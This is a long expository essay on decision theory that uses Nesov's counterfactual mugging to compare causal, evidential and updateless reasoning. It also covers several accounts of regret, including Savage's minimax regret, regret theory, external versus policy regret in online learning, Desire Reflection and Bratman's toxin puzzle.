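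One could answer the objection that Omega would be lying to its simulation by saying that a line spoken inside a simulation is no more a lie than an actor's line. Or Omega could say something true of both agents, such as "Either you are my simulation or the coin landed tails." But an agent that hears this does not know how the coin landed, and Nesov's problem is difficult because the agent does know. If Omega instead says plainly that the coin landed tails, and this is true for whoever hears it, the agent can infer that it is not a simulation run on heads, so under CDT it should refuse to pay.

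The simulated agent must also care how much money the real person has. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that this assumption may fail. A self-interested person might care about anyone who shares their identity, and a simulation that began a few seconds ago has the same memories and plans. Others think continuity matters. Someone who would object to being thrown into the sun, even if a perfect simulation of them carried on, has little reason to treat a copy's money as their own.

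Even slight concern for the real person can be enough to make the agent pay. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated and, if simulated, values a dollar for the real person at c times a dollar of its own. If it doesn't mind losing simulated money that is about to disappear, paying is better when c is above 0.01. If it minds losing the simulated $100 as much as real money, c has to be above 0.02. An agent with no concern for the real person still refuses.

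### When counting copies gives different advice

The simulation argument and the updateless argument are different, although they agree about Nesov's offer and it is easy to mistake one for a version of the other. They disagree if Omega instead asks for $101 on tails, gives a predicted payer only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations of the agent on heads rather than one.

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $101, a loss of 50¢. An updateless agent refuses. But an agent that hears the request could be either of the two simulations or the real person. If it considers all three equally likely, and thinks that a simulation's payment earns the real person $100, it values paying at

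⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33

and so it pays. If Omega made this offer a thousand times, the agent would expect to lose about $500 in total, while calculating on each occasion that it was making a good bargain.

The calculation wrongly counts the same prize twice, because heads involves two simulated payments but only one $100 prize. An agent can avoid the error by crediting each simulation with half the prize, or by giving each side of the coin its original probability of one half and then dividing the probability of heads between the two simulations.

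| How the agent calculates | Value of paying |
|---|---|
| Three equally likely selves, full credit to each simulation | +$33.00 |
| Three equally likely selves, half credit to each simulation | −$0.33 |
| Half the credence to each side of the coin, full credit to each simulation | −$0.50 |
| Policy judged before the toss | −$0.50 |

Both corrections produce the right sign, but the first is not always valid under CDT. A CDT agent considers what difference its own payment makes, given what the other simulation does. If Omega consults one of the two simulations at random, each payment makes half the difference, and CDT gives the result in the second row. If Omega awards the prize only when both simulations pay, an agent that expects the other to pay thinks its own payment makes the full difference of $100, so it pays, as in the first row. An agent that expects the other to refuse thinks its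 payment earns nothing, so it refuses.

CDT's advice therefore depends on how Omega combines the simulations, how many it runs, and how the agent divides its credence among them. None of these details changes what a payer gains or loses when the coin lands heads or tails, and an updateless agent needs only those amounts and their probabilities. One can choose a rule for dividing credence that makes CDT give the updateless answer in a particular case, but that rule needs its own justification.

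### Predictors that do not simulate

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because an agent could make its choice unpredictable by basing it on any internal process that the predictor failed to reproduce. For example, if a person decides "at random" whether to pay, the result may depend on so much of the brain that only a very detailed simulation could predict it.

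This is plausible for a predictor that must never be wrong about anyone, but at Nesov's stakes Omega needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. A close friend could probably do that without reproducing anybody's brain. Omega might also know that a person has a firm rule against giving money to strangers, or prove from an agent's program that it always pays. Most people don't make this choice at random, so Omega can predict them well even if it sometimes fails with those who do.

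If the agent knows that Omega predicts in one of these ways, it has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation. CDT then values paying at −$100 again and refuses. The updateless agent still pays, because Omega's method doesn't change the policy's expected value, which remains $4,950 for an accurate predictor. In the $101 offer, by contrast, CDT may pay while an updateless agent refuses.

A last variation adds a copy of the agent that has no influence on the prediction. Omega predicts without simulating anyone, but if the coin lands heads, a friend of the agent runs a simulation of it. The friend tells the simulation that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100 in Omega's name. The friend has no money and no contact with Omega. An agent that knows this and hears the request may again think there is an even chance that it is the simulation.

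CDT still recommends refusing. Paying has no effect on Omega if the agent is the friend's simulation and loses $100 if the agent is real, so its expected cost is $50. EDT now recommends paying. If the agent is the simulation, the coin landed heads, and its willingness to pay is strong evidence that Omega has predicted payment and given the real person $10,000. If Omega is accurate and the agent cares only about the real person's money, the expected value of paying under EDT is $4,950. Without the friend, EDT recommends refusing. Adding the friend doesn't change the offer, the prediction or the money, and an updateless agent pays in either case.

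## How regret is measured, and what each measure recommends

If the coin lands tails, a payer ends up $100 behind a refuser, and if it lands heads, a refuser ends up $10,000 behind a payer. These shortfalls are regrets in the technical sense, meaning the difference between what an agent obtained and what a specified alternative would have given it. An agent can have a regret of $10,000 without feeling anything or even knowing about it. This definition doesn't settle whether a payer ought to wish it had refused.

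The size of an agent's regret depends on what we let change along with its choice. If we compare policies, Omega's prediction changes too, because Omega would have predicted that an agent with a policy of paying would pay. We can also compare acts while holding the prediction fixed. The agent then has no regret on heads, because it performs no act there and what it would have done on tails can't change the prediction. On tails, the prediction doesn't affect the agent's payoff, so both comparisons give the same amount of regret.

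| Agent and branch | Result | Regret against the other policy | Regret against the other act, prediction fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer on tails | −$100 | $100 | $100 |
| Payer on heads | +$10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuser on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuser on heads | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

The two regret columns differ only in the last row, but that is enough to reverse the advice of a well-known decision rule.

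### Minimising the largest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule now called minimax regret. The agent finds the largest regret each option could bring in any state of the world, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. When we compare policies, the payer's largest regret is $100 and the refuser's is $10,000, so the rule favours paying. When we compare acts with the prediction fixed, the payer's largest regret is still $100 but the refuser's is zero, so the rule favours refusing.

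The first result also requires the agent to keep heads on its list of states. An agent that removes heads after seeing tails can compare only the two tails rows, and it refuses to pay regardless of which column it uses.

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, point out that Savage's rule makes no use of probabilities. An updateless agent using the rule therefore doesn't have to decide which prior to judge its policy from. But if only Omega's offer is on the list, the policy comparison favours paying whenever the prize exceeds the payment, even if heads has a one-in-a-million chance and a payer can expect to lose $99.99.

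The agent must also decide which states to list. Suppose it adds a meeting with No-mega, who gives $10,000 to refusers. A payer who meets No-mega has a regret of $10,000, so the two policies tie. If No-mega offers $1 million, Savage's rule favours refusing, however unlikely the meeting is. An agent with a prior could give No-mega a low weight. An agent using Savage's rule can only include No-mega or leave it out.

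### What else the comparison holds fixed

*Regret in Games* defines a player's regret as the gap between what he gets and the most he believes he could have got by choosing differently, given the other players' strategies. A strategy specifies how a player responds to what he observes, so his moves can change while his strategy stays the same. If Omega observes the agent's policy and Omega's strategy is to reward payers on heads, a refuser has a regret of $10,000 on heads. But if we model the prediction as a move Omega has already made without observing the policy, holding Omega's strategy fixed also fixes the prediction, and the refuser's regret is zero. The definition does not specify which of these models to use.

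We also have to decide whether the coin would have landed the same way if the agent had chosen differently. Battigalli and colleagues contrast two cases. A person who stays out of the stock market can find out what an investment would have earned, because the market would have moved the same way. Someone who skips a bet at the casino and flips a coin at home learns nothing about how the bet would have turned out.

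The table treats Omega's coin like the stock market, with the same outcome whichever policy the agent follows. This fits Nesov's case because the coin lands before the agent chooses. If each policy had its own toss, a refuser would compare its $0 with the $4,950 that a payer could expect, so its regret would be $4,950 whether its own coin landed heads or tails.

Regret can also depend on what the agent believes he would have done later if he had chosen differently, as Krähmer and Stone (2005) examine in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. Suppose a student chooses economics over philosophy and later chooses a career. How much he regrets his degree depends on what he thinks he would have done as a philosophy graduate. They treat the economist and the philosopher as two possible selves, each of whom does the best he can given correct beliefs about what the other would do. If the student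 could commit to a whole plan at the start, he would simply compare complete plans.

Suppose Omega lets an agent enrol in its scheme before the coin toss, but the agent cannot bind itself to pay. A CDT agent declines to enrol, and the coin lands heads. Compared with enrolling and being willing to pay, its regret is $10,000. But the agent knows it would have refused to pay on tails. Omega would have foreseen this and given it nothing on heads, so its regret is zero compared with enrolling and then acting as it actually would have. The $10,000 counts as a missed opportunity only if the agent could have chosen to be willing to pay.

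### Regret as part of an option's value

So far, regret has only been a comparison of results. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out in 1982, an agent expects to feel regret and counts that against an option when choosing. David Bell made a similar proposal the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. He suggested that people seem to violate expected utility theory partly because they care about more than money. For example, someone may accept a lower return to avoid discovering that another choice would have been better.

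A later version of the theory, which also covers choices among more than two options, gives option a the following value in state s:

U(a, s) = V(a, s) − f(B(s) − V(a, s))

Here V is the value of the result apart from any regret, and B(s) is the value of the best result that any option would have given in that state. The function f turns a shortfall into a cost. It is zero when there is no shortfall and rises as the shortfall grows. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected U. (Loomes and Sugden also allowed for rejoicing, the pleasure of having chosen better than one might have.)

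Before the toss, an agent that compares policies and values dollars at face value gets

Payer: ½ × (−$100 − f($100)) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 − ½ f($100)

Refuser: ½ × $0 + ½ × (−f($10,000)) = −½ f($10,000)

Before the toss, paying is already the better policy, and anticipated regret increases its lead because missing $10,000 causes more regret than losing $100. After tails, the same theory values paying at −$100 − f($100) and refusing at zero, so anticipated regret adds to the case for refusing. Anticipated regret therefore cannot settle whether to judge the choice before or after the toss, because it strengthens the case for whichever option is better at that time. If the agent judged the choice before the toss but treated the prediction as fixed, paying would lose $50 on average and regret would again count against it.

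When f is a straight line, so that each dollar of shortfall subtracts k dollars, regret does not change the choice. The payer leads by $4,950 × (1 + k) before the toss, and the refuser leads by $100 × (1 + k) after tails. Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds whenever the agent's choice does not affect what it learns about chance and the other players. Under that condition, the best result available in hindsight is the same on average whatever the agent chooses. For Omega's offer this average is $5,000, so regret multiplies what each policy earns on average by 1 + k and then subtracts k × $5,000.

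The result can fail if refusing keeps the agent from learning how the coin landed. Suppose Omega offers only $140 on heads, k is 1, and the agent decides before the toss whether to accept, which means it will pay if asked. An agent that declines and never learns how the coin landed compares its $0 with the $20 it could have expected from accepting.

| Choice before the toss | Expected gain | Average regret | Value with k = 1 |
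|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $20 | $50 | −$30 |
| Decline, then learn the result | $0 | $70 | −$70 |
| Decline, never learn the result | $0 | $20 | −$20 |

This agent accepts if it will learn how the coin landed whichever it chooses, and declines if declining lets it avoid finding out. With the usual $10,000 prize, however, it accepts in both cases, because not knowing lowers a refuser's average regret only from $5,000 to $4,950.

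A Dutch field study that Krähmer and Stone cite fits this pattern. The Postcode Lottery picks winners by postcode, so people who did not buy a ticket can learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Anticipated regret helped predict who played that lottery, but not who played the State Lottery, where non-players get no such news. Early laboratory experiments found the choices that the original theory predicts, but later ones showed that those choices depend largely on how the options are presented.

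Krähmer and Stone note that if people judged their decisions only by the information they had at the time, regret would not alter their behaviour, and they would choose as expected utility maximisers do. On this measure, an agent that bound itself before the toss to pay has no regret after tails, while one that decides to pay after seeing tails has a regret of $100.

### External regret and policy regret

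In online learning, algorithms choose repeatedly and learn from the results, and computer scientists use regret to assess them. The standard measure is external regret, which compares what the algorithm earned with what the best single action would have earned in the same sequence of circumstances. This makes sense for weather forecasting, since a different forecast would not have changed the weather.

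External regret makes less sense when the circumstances depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object that it then describes an impossible situation, in which the player makes different choices but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. They propose policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the different choices.

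Let a₁, …, aₜ be the choices up to round t, and let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be what they earn in that round. Compared with a fixed action a, over all the rounds, the two measures are

External regret: Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret: Σ uₜ(a, …, a, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

In both cases, a is the action that maximizes the difference. External regret keeps the actual history and replaces only the current choice, whereas policy regret replaces the whole history.

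The two regrets can be compared by repeating Omega's offer for T rounds and seeing what a learner designed to reduce each one does. In each round, the agent decides whether to pay before the coin is tossed. On tails, it carries out that decision. On heads, Omega predicts from past play and gives the agent $10,000 if it decided to pay in the previous round. There is no prize in the first round. In this version, paying has an ordinary causal benefit, as sharing did for the farmers, so even a CDT agent should pay if it looks far enough ahead.

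An agent that always pays loses an average of $50 a round and gains an average of $5,000 in every round after the first, so its expected total over T rounds is $4,950T − $5,000. To find its external regret, we keep Omega's favourable predictions fixed and replace every payment with a refusal. The agent would have kept every prize and saved an average of $50 a round, so its expected external regret is $50T. To find its policy regret, we let Omega react to the refusals. An agent that always refuses wins no prizes and earns nothing, so a constant payer has no policy regret from the second round on.

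For an agent that always refuses, the figures are reversed. If we leave Omega's predictions of refusal in place, paying would only have lost money, so the agent's external regret is zero. But had it paid from the start, it could have expected $4,950T − $5,000, and this is its policy regret. Over a hundred rounds, the expected figures are:

| Behaviour | Winnings | External regret | Policy regret |
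|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $490,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $490,000 |

External regret does not depend on the size of the prize. If Omega offered $1 million instead of $10,000, an agent who always pays would still have an external regret of $50 a round. If Omega asked for nothing on tails but still rewarded only those who chose to pay, payers and refusers would both have zero external regret, even though refusers would miss out on $5,000 a round.

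### Why the learner comes to refuse

Designers usually want a learner's average regret per round to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Suppose the learner chooses to pay in N of T rounds. Whatever Omega predicted, each choice to pay lowers that round's expected result by $50, so the learner's external regret is $50N. The average, $50N/T, approaches zero only if N/T, the share of rounds in which the learner chooses to pay, does too.

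Suppose the learner chooses to pay in N of T rounds. Each choice to pay costs $50 on average and can bring at most one chance of a prize in the next round, with an expected value of $5,000. The learner's total expected winnings therefore cannot exceed $4,950N. As N/T approaches zero, its average winnings per round also approach zero, and its policy regret approaches $4,950 a round.

This happens to a learner that keeps a running score for each action, recording what that action would have earned given Omega's prediction in each round. When Omega awards a prize, both scores rise by $10,000, because the prediction is already fixed. On tails, only the score for paying falls, by $100. Refusing therefore gains an average lead of $50 a round, and the learner starts to refuse. Omega then stops awarding prizes, but both scores lose them equally, so refusing still scores higher. Arora and colleagues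 warn that an algorithm can achieve low external regret in this way by "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer find the same difficulty in a version of Newcomb's problem in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). The agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. That option pays ¼ + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first gets ¾, but the second would have paid 1, so its regret is ¼. An agent that always chooses the second gets only ¼, but has no regret because the first would also have paid ¼. If regret is calculated with the payoffs held fixed, minimising it therefore leads to the lowest reward available.

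Sometimes an agent can hardly avoid this kind of regret. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) gives a proof in which Dan must choose one of n boxes while Emma, who is uncertain what he will do, considers his choice. Omega knows how probable Emma thinks each choice is, and it puts the only reward in a box that she thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. With a hundred boxes, Emma must be at least 99 percent confident that Dan will choose an empty one. However Dan chooses, she expects that another box would have been better. Positive regret with the contents held fixed is therefore weak evidence that someone chose badly.

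*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some settings no learner can keep both measures low. The repeated offer is such a setting. For average policy regret to approach zero, the learner must pay in nearly every round, which makes its external regret close to $50 a round. The paper also shows that the conflict disappears in games where both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and whose choices change little, on average, after a small change in recent play. Omega does not meet this condition, because a single refusal cancels the next prize.

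A small change is enough to make the learner pay this Omega. The learner repeats each choice for two rounds and updates its scores only after the second. Choosing to pay in both rounds costs $100 on average, but the first choice also secures a chance of a prize in the second round, worth $5,000 on average. Any prize in the first round depends on the previous pair, so it adds the same amount to both scores. Paying therefore scores $4,900 more per pair on average, and the learner learns to pay under the same scoring method that previously led it to refuse.

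Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that a more general version of this method works against any opponent who reacts only to a limited number of the learner's recent choices. The learner repeats each choice for longer than the opponent's memory, and uses longer blocks when there are more rounds to play. If the original algorithm's external regret grows like the square root of T, the new algorithm's policy regret grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the average policy regret per round still approaches zero.

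No such method works against every opponent with an unlimited memory. Suppose some opponents reward a player forever if its first choice was to pay, and others if its first choice was to refuse. A learner must choose before it has any evidence about which kind it faces. After that, nothing it does affects its results, so its external regret in every later round is zero even if it has permanently lost the reward. Nesov's agent also gets only one choice that counts, and must make it without evidence from earlier rounds.

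## Whether a payer who lost should regret paying

An agent that paid Omega on tails is $100 poorer than if it had refused. This shortfall is regret in the technical sense, but people usually use the word to mean a painful wish that things had gone differently. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that the thought behind this wish is "how much better if it had been otherwise". *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, a paper on his proposal, points out that people can have this thought about events they had no part in as well as about their own acts. The payer might wish that the coin had landed heads, that it had kept the money, or that it had followed a different policy, and the case for each wish is different.

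### The coin, the payment and the policy

Wishing that the coin had landed heads is compatible with every theory in the dispute, since the payer wanted the $10,000 that heads would have brought. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* suggests the name "patient regret" for regret about misfortunes that a person did nothing to produce. The payer chose to pay but had no control over Omega's coin, just as someone who chooses to buy a losing lottery ticket has no control over the draw.

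This wish makes less sense if Omega used a digit of pi. According to the same paper, the alternative a person regrets missing should be fairly close to what actually happened. Otherwise the regret becomes fanciful, like regretting not finding Aladdin's lamp today. A coin could easily have bounced once more, but the digit could not have been different. The payer could still wish that Omega had picked another digit.

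Wishing that it had refused is harder for an updateless agent to justify. The policy of paying requires only one act, handing over the $100 on tails, so an agent that would have kept the money then would have been a refuser. The payer can't wish that it had made an exception this once and still endorse the policy, because this was the only occasion on which the policy required anything. It can still miss the money and admit that refusing would have left it richer.

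An updateless agent also has no reason to regret the policy itself when the coin lands tails. The policy's expected value of $4,950 already included a one-half chance of losing $100, so losing gives the agent no information that the calculation left out.

These conclusions about the payment and the policy are inferences, because Dai's and Meacham's rules rank policies and strategies but don't cover how an agent should feel afterwards. Other theories allow other combinations of regret and approval. A CDT agent that bound itself to pay before the toss may wish on tails that it hadn't, and still think that binding itself was right given what it knew. Someone who shares MacAskill's view can be glad to be the sort of agent that pays and still regret the payment as a mistake.

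*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) quotes a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa to call behaviour irrational if the person, after seeing an analysis of her choices, would have liked to decide differently. By this standard, whether paying is rational would depend on the payer. An updateless payer could study both the ex ante and the ex post calculations and still be content. A follower of CDT who paid in a moment of confusion would wish he had kept the money, so the same payment would be irrational for him.

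### Foreseeing regret

In *Non, je ne regrette rien*, Edith Piaf sang that she regretted nothing. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turns this into a requirement of rationality, that a person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He states a version of it as an equation, which he calls Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to a person now, and the right-hand side is how desirable she now expects it to be to her later. She can still prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that by tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch instead. If she did, a fruit seller could charge her once to order the banana and again to cancel it. Arntzenius's argument needs only the weaker requirement that merely updating on evidence should never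 produce such a conflict.

He argues that EDT violates even this. Mary faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1, the other holds either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. She types her choice into a computer. Before it takes effect, she sees what both boxes contain, and by then she is no longer quite sure what she typed. Before she looks, the expected value under EDT is $9 for taking only the uncertain box and $2 for taking both. Once she has seen the contents, taking both is better by $1 whatever they are, and she knew this from the start.

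*Desire Reflection*, a blog post written in reply, questions whether EDT has this problem and sketches a proof that reflection for desires follows from reflection for beliefs. But the proof covers someone who knows what value she will later place on an option. Mary doesn't know whether she will value taking both boxes at $1 or at $11. She knows only that she will value it at $1 more than the alternative, so the proof does not seem to apply to her.

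We can put an EDT agent in Mary's position by changing Omega's offer. Suppose Omega has already made an almost perfect prediction. Before the toss, the agent types in whether it will pay on tails. It then sees the prediction, but not the coin, and is slightly unsure what it typed. The table gives EDT's values to the nearest few dollars.

| Answer | Before seeing the prediction | After seeing "will pay" | After seeing "will refuse" |
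|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | $4,950 | −$50 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

An EDT agent types "pay", knowing that it will soon wish it had typed "refuse". CDT and updateless agents foresee no regret. A CDT agent prefers refusing to pay the $50 from the start, because its answer can't affect a prediction that Omega has already made. An updateless agent prefers paying throughout, because it doesn't condition on the prediction.

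In Nesov's original case, neither payers nor refusers have to violate Desire Reflection, because the agent chooses after tails and has nothing more to learn. Under CDT and EDT, refusing is $100 better both when the agent chooses and afterwards. Under an updateless theory, paying is $4,950 better at both times. An agent violates Piaf's maxim here only if it acts against its own ranking, as when a follower of CDT pays out of loyalty to an old commitment, knowing it will wish it had not.

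Desire Reflection is also too weak to rule out a change of mind on tails. A CDT agent that hears of the deal before Omega makes its prediction values being a payer at $4,950. Later it will value being a payer at $10,000 if the coin lands heads and at −$100 if it lands tails, which again averages $4,950. The agent therefore satisfies Desire Reflection, although it would pay someone now to stop it from refusing on tails.

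Arntzenius supports the weaker requirement, Desire Reflection, by imagining a friend who shares your initial beliefs and values, learns something more, and is allowed only to tell you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you should surely take the friend's advice, and should trust your better-informed future self in the same way. But suppose the friend has seen Omega's coin and reasons as CDT or EDT recommends. On tails he tells you to refuse, and on heads nobody asks you for anything. If you always take his advice, you never pay, so Omega gives you nothing on heads, and your expected winnings before the toss are $4,950 lower. An updateless agent satisfies Desire Reflection, but it can accept this argument for the requirement only if the argument excludes cases in which being disposed to take the advice changes the payoffs.

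Arntzenius would probably resist that exclusion. He describes people who see $10 in one box and $1 in the other and take only the $10, because they have a habit that the predictor rewards. They end up richer than followers of CDT and EDT, but he still calls them insane. He wrote two years before Nesov's post, so we can only infer that he would say the same of someone who gives up $100 after seeing tails.

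### Joyce's reply

CDT satisfies Desire Reflection in Newcomb's problem but leads to foreseeable regret in other cases. In a case that Arntzenius takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values pressing at 10 if he survives and at −100 if he is a psychopath himself, and he values doing nothing at zero. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is one, so CDT values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But pressing is the sort of thing a psychopath would do. Once Johnny is sure that he will press, he raises the chance to 90 percent, and pressing is then worth −89. If he decides against it, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is then worth 10, so he regrets either decision as soon as he makes it.

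Arntzenius proposes that Johnny gradually adjust his confidence that he will press until neither option looks better, which happens at roughly one in ten. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, because it means using the theory to assess people's confidence about what they will do instead of their actions.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, recommends a similar process of deliberation but rejects the maxim. He holds that rationality requires an agent only to maximise causal expected utility, using all available evidence about the likely effects of its acts. An agent can do this while knowing that it will regret the result, and in some outlandish cases it will regret whatever it does. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce and argues that Arntzenius's solution often depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly.

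If Joyce is right, telling a payer "you will regret it" is not enough to defeat the case for paying. But CDT still recommends refusing on tails, so paying is not rational by Joyce's standard.

### Bratman's condition and the toxin puzzle

The philosopher Michael Bratman uses future regret to decide when a person should stick to a plan. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he argues that we need plans because we have limited time to think and can't coordinate our activities unless we can predict what we will do. It is harder to say when we should stick to a plan instead of doing what now looks best.

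Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* describes the two answers that Bratman rejects. Under resolution, people should carry out the plans they have made, but this leaves them unable to respond when they come to evaluate their options differently. Under sophistication, people should plan only what they will still prefer when the time comes, but this cannot explain why someone should ever resist a temptation that they now prefer to give in to. Bratman adds a no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide into two parts: at the plan's end, you would be glad if you had stuck to it, and you would regret it if you had abandoned it.

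Suppose a woman plans to stop at one glass of wine because she has to work later, but at dinner she would rather have a second. By the end of the evening, she would be glad if she had stopped at one and sorry if she had not. She meets both parts of the condition, so she should keep to her plan.

Bratman also applies the condition to a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. But if you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

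Drinking the toxin fails both parts of Bratman's condition. Afterward, a person who drank it would have been ill for nothing, since the money was already hers, and a person who changed her mind would have the million and no regrets. Bratman (2017) says in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that someone who plans rationally supposes it will be rationally permissible to carry out the plan when the time comes. If drinking will not be permissible tomorrow, a rational person cannot plan on it tonight, so she does not get the million. Gauthier disagrees. He thinks a person who has sincerely formed the intention should consider only acts compatible with it, and should therefore drink.

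Bratman's condition concerns carrying out a plan, so it applies only to a payer that already had one. Suppose the agent heard of the deal before the toss and resolved to pay. On tails it pays, which completes the plan. If the agent then judges by CDT or EDT, it is not glad to have paid and would not have regretted refusing, so both parts of the condition fail. If it judges as an updateless agent, it is glad to have turned out to be a payer and would have regretted turning out to be a refuser, so both parts hold. The condition can't settle whether to pay, because what the agent will regret depends on which standard it uses to look back.

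The payer does worse than the toxin drinker in outcome alone. The drinker has a million dollars from forming her intention, whereas the payer's resolution has led only to a loss. Anyone who thinks the drinker should have changed her mind has at least as much reason to say the same of the payer.

Hinchman's (2017) account in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* is more favorable to the payer. He distinguishes disappointment with a plan's results from "trust-regret", which is regret at having trusted the intention in the first place, and he explains the stability of intentions by our aim of avoiding trust-regret. A payer that resolved to pay before the toss can be disappointed by the loss and still see nothing foolish in having relied on its resolution, because it had the odds right and had planned for either result.

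### Envying someone else's choice

Yudkowsky argues that regret can show that a person has misunderstood rationality. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he considers people who take both boxes, leave with $1,000, and wish they had been irrational enough to leave with a million. He replies that their idea of rationality must be wrong. In his view, a rational agent can reasonably envy another person's wealth or talents, but should never envy a mere choice, because it could have made that choice too.

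Committed two-boxers say they regret nothing, because the opaque box was empty and taking both boxes got them $1,000 instead of nothing. They envy the people whose opaque box the predictor filled, but nothing they could have done when choosing would have filled their own.

Yudkowsky's principle gives no single answer for Omega's offer. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, one-boxers usually end up richer, so only two-boxers have anyone to envy. But with Omega's offer, the payer can envy the refuser if the coin lands tails, and the refuser can envy the payer if it lands heads. Comparing them over both branches would favour paying, but that comparison assumes the updateless standard, so the principle gives no independent support for paying.

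The principle is a stronger objection to refusing when it is applied before the toss. A CDT agent that knows of the deal, and whose policy Omega hasn't read yet, hopes it will pay on tails but expects to refuse. It therefore wishes it were going to be less rational by its own standard, and Yudkowsky would say the standard is at fault.

### Giving way to anticipated regret

Regret that comes after the payment can't cost the payer its chance of a prize on this toss, but anticipated regret can. Suppose an agent endorses the policy of paying. On tails it imagines going home without its $100, and with probability r this changes its mind. Omega runs an accurate simulation, which also gives way with probability r. Before the toss, the agent's expected gain is

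½ × (1 − r) × $10,000 − ½ × (1 − r) × $100 = $4,950 × (1 − r)

A one-in-ten chance of refusing to pay therefore lowers the agent's expected gain by $495. If the agent is certain to refuse, r is 1 and the expected gain is zero. Omega predicts what the agent would do when asked, so an agent that sincerely approves of paying but would always refuse gets no more than any other refuser.

An exception for cases of especially painful regret would not help. Omega asks for the money only on tails, when paying is certain to bring a loss. If the prospect of that loss justifies an exception, the exception applies every time Omega asks.

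The agent doesn't have to stop feeling regret. If it pays the $100 and is then miserable for a week, it is as reliable as an agent that pays cheerfully, provided that the prospect of misery doesn't change its decision. Paying may be easier if the agent expects the regret and knows that it won't be new information about the offer.

### When regret should change the policy

Sometimes a loss does contain new information. Hammond distinguishes the consequences of a mistake that the person should have recognised beforehand from the unlucky results of a rational choice. He illustrates the first kind with an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because that seems little compared with the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car. His error does not involve chance, and noticing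 it should change what he buys.

A payer can likewise ask whether its loss is evidence of an error or only bad luck. One possible error is a wrong prior. Suppose Omega makes a new offer every week with the same coin, and bases each prize on what the agent would have done that week on tails. The agent initially assigns a 90 percent probability to the coin being fair and 10 percent to it landing heads on average once in 200 tosses. After one tails, it should still give heads a probability of about 41 percent on the next toss, so it should keep paying. After ten tails in a row, the probability is about 0.95 percent. Paying breaks even at 0.99 percent, so the agent should now refuse.

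An updateless agent also stops at this point, for the same reason that its answers changed as someone drew balls from Dai's urn. (An agent that had never thought of a biased coin would need something like open-minded updatelessness to make the change.)

The agent may also have misread the situation. Suppose it paid because it thought that only payers could win the prize. On rereading Omega's terms, it finds that everyone whose coin lands heads receives $10,000. The agent made a careless mistake, since Omega had told the truth. Under these terms, a refuser can expect $5,000 and a payer $4,950, so being willing to pay costs $50 on average.

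The promise may also have been false. Suppose the agent believed that one such request in five came from a genuine Omega, which made the policy of paying worth 0.2 × $10,000 − $100 = $1,900 per request. It then learns that the police have investigated 400 such requests and found only one genuine. At that rate, the prize averages $25 per request, so the policy loses an average of $75 each time.

If the coin was fair, the agent understood the terms correctly, and Omega was honest and accurate, then the agent was only unlucky. The policy of paying has the same expected value for a new toss as it had for the old one.

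| What the payer finds out | Paying compared with refusing, as first judged | As judged now | Answer to a new offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has landed tails ten times and is probably biased | +$4,450 | −$4 | Refuse |
| Refusers can win the prize too | +$4,950 | −$50 | Refuse |
| One request in 400 is genuine | +$1,900 | −$75 | Refuse |
| A fair coin landed tails | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | Pay |

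The payer may feel equally bad in all four cases, since it lost $100 in each. How strongly it regrets paying is therefore a poor guide to whether it should change its policy.

### Regret without a wrong choice

An agent may have good reason to change its policy without having any reason to blame itself for following it. McQueen (2017) argues in *When Should we Regret?* that people should reject regret about a decision if the reasons available to them at the time justified it. Sam, who loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick. She may resolve never to eat it again, but she should not blame herself for ordering it. David knows that he reacts badly to alcohol but drinks a strong cocktail on a first date to make a good impression. He should accept his regret, because he already had the information that counted against drinking, and the regret may help him choose better next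 time.

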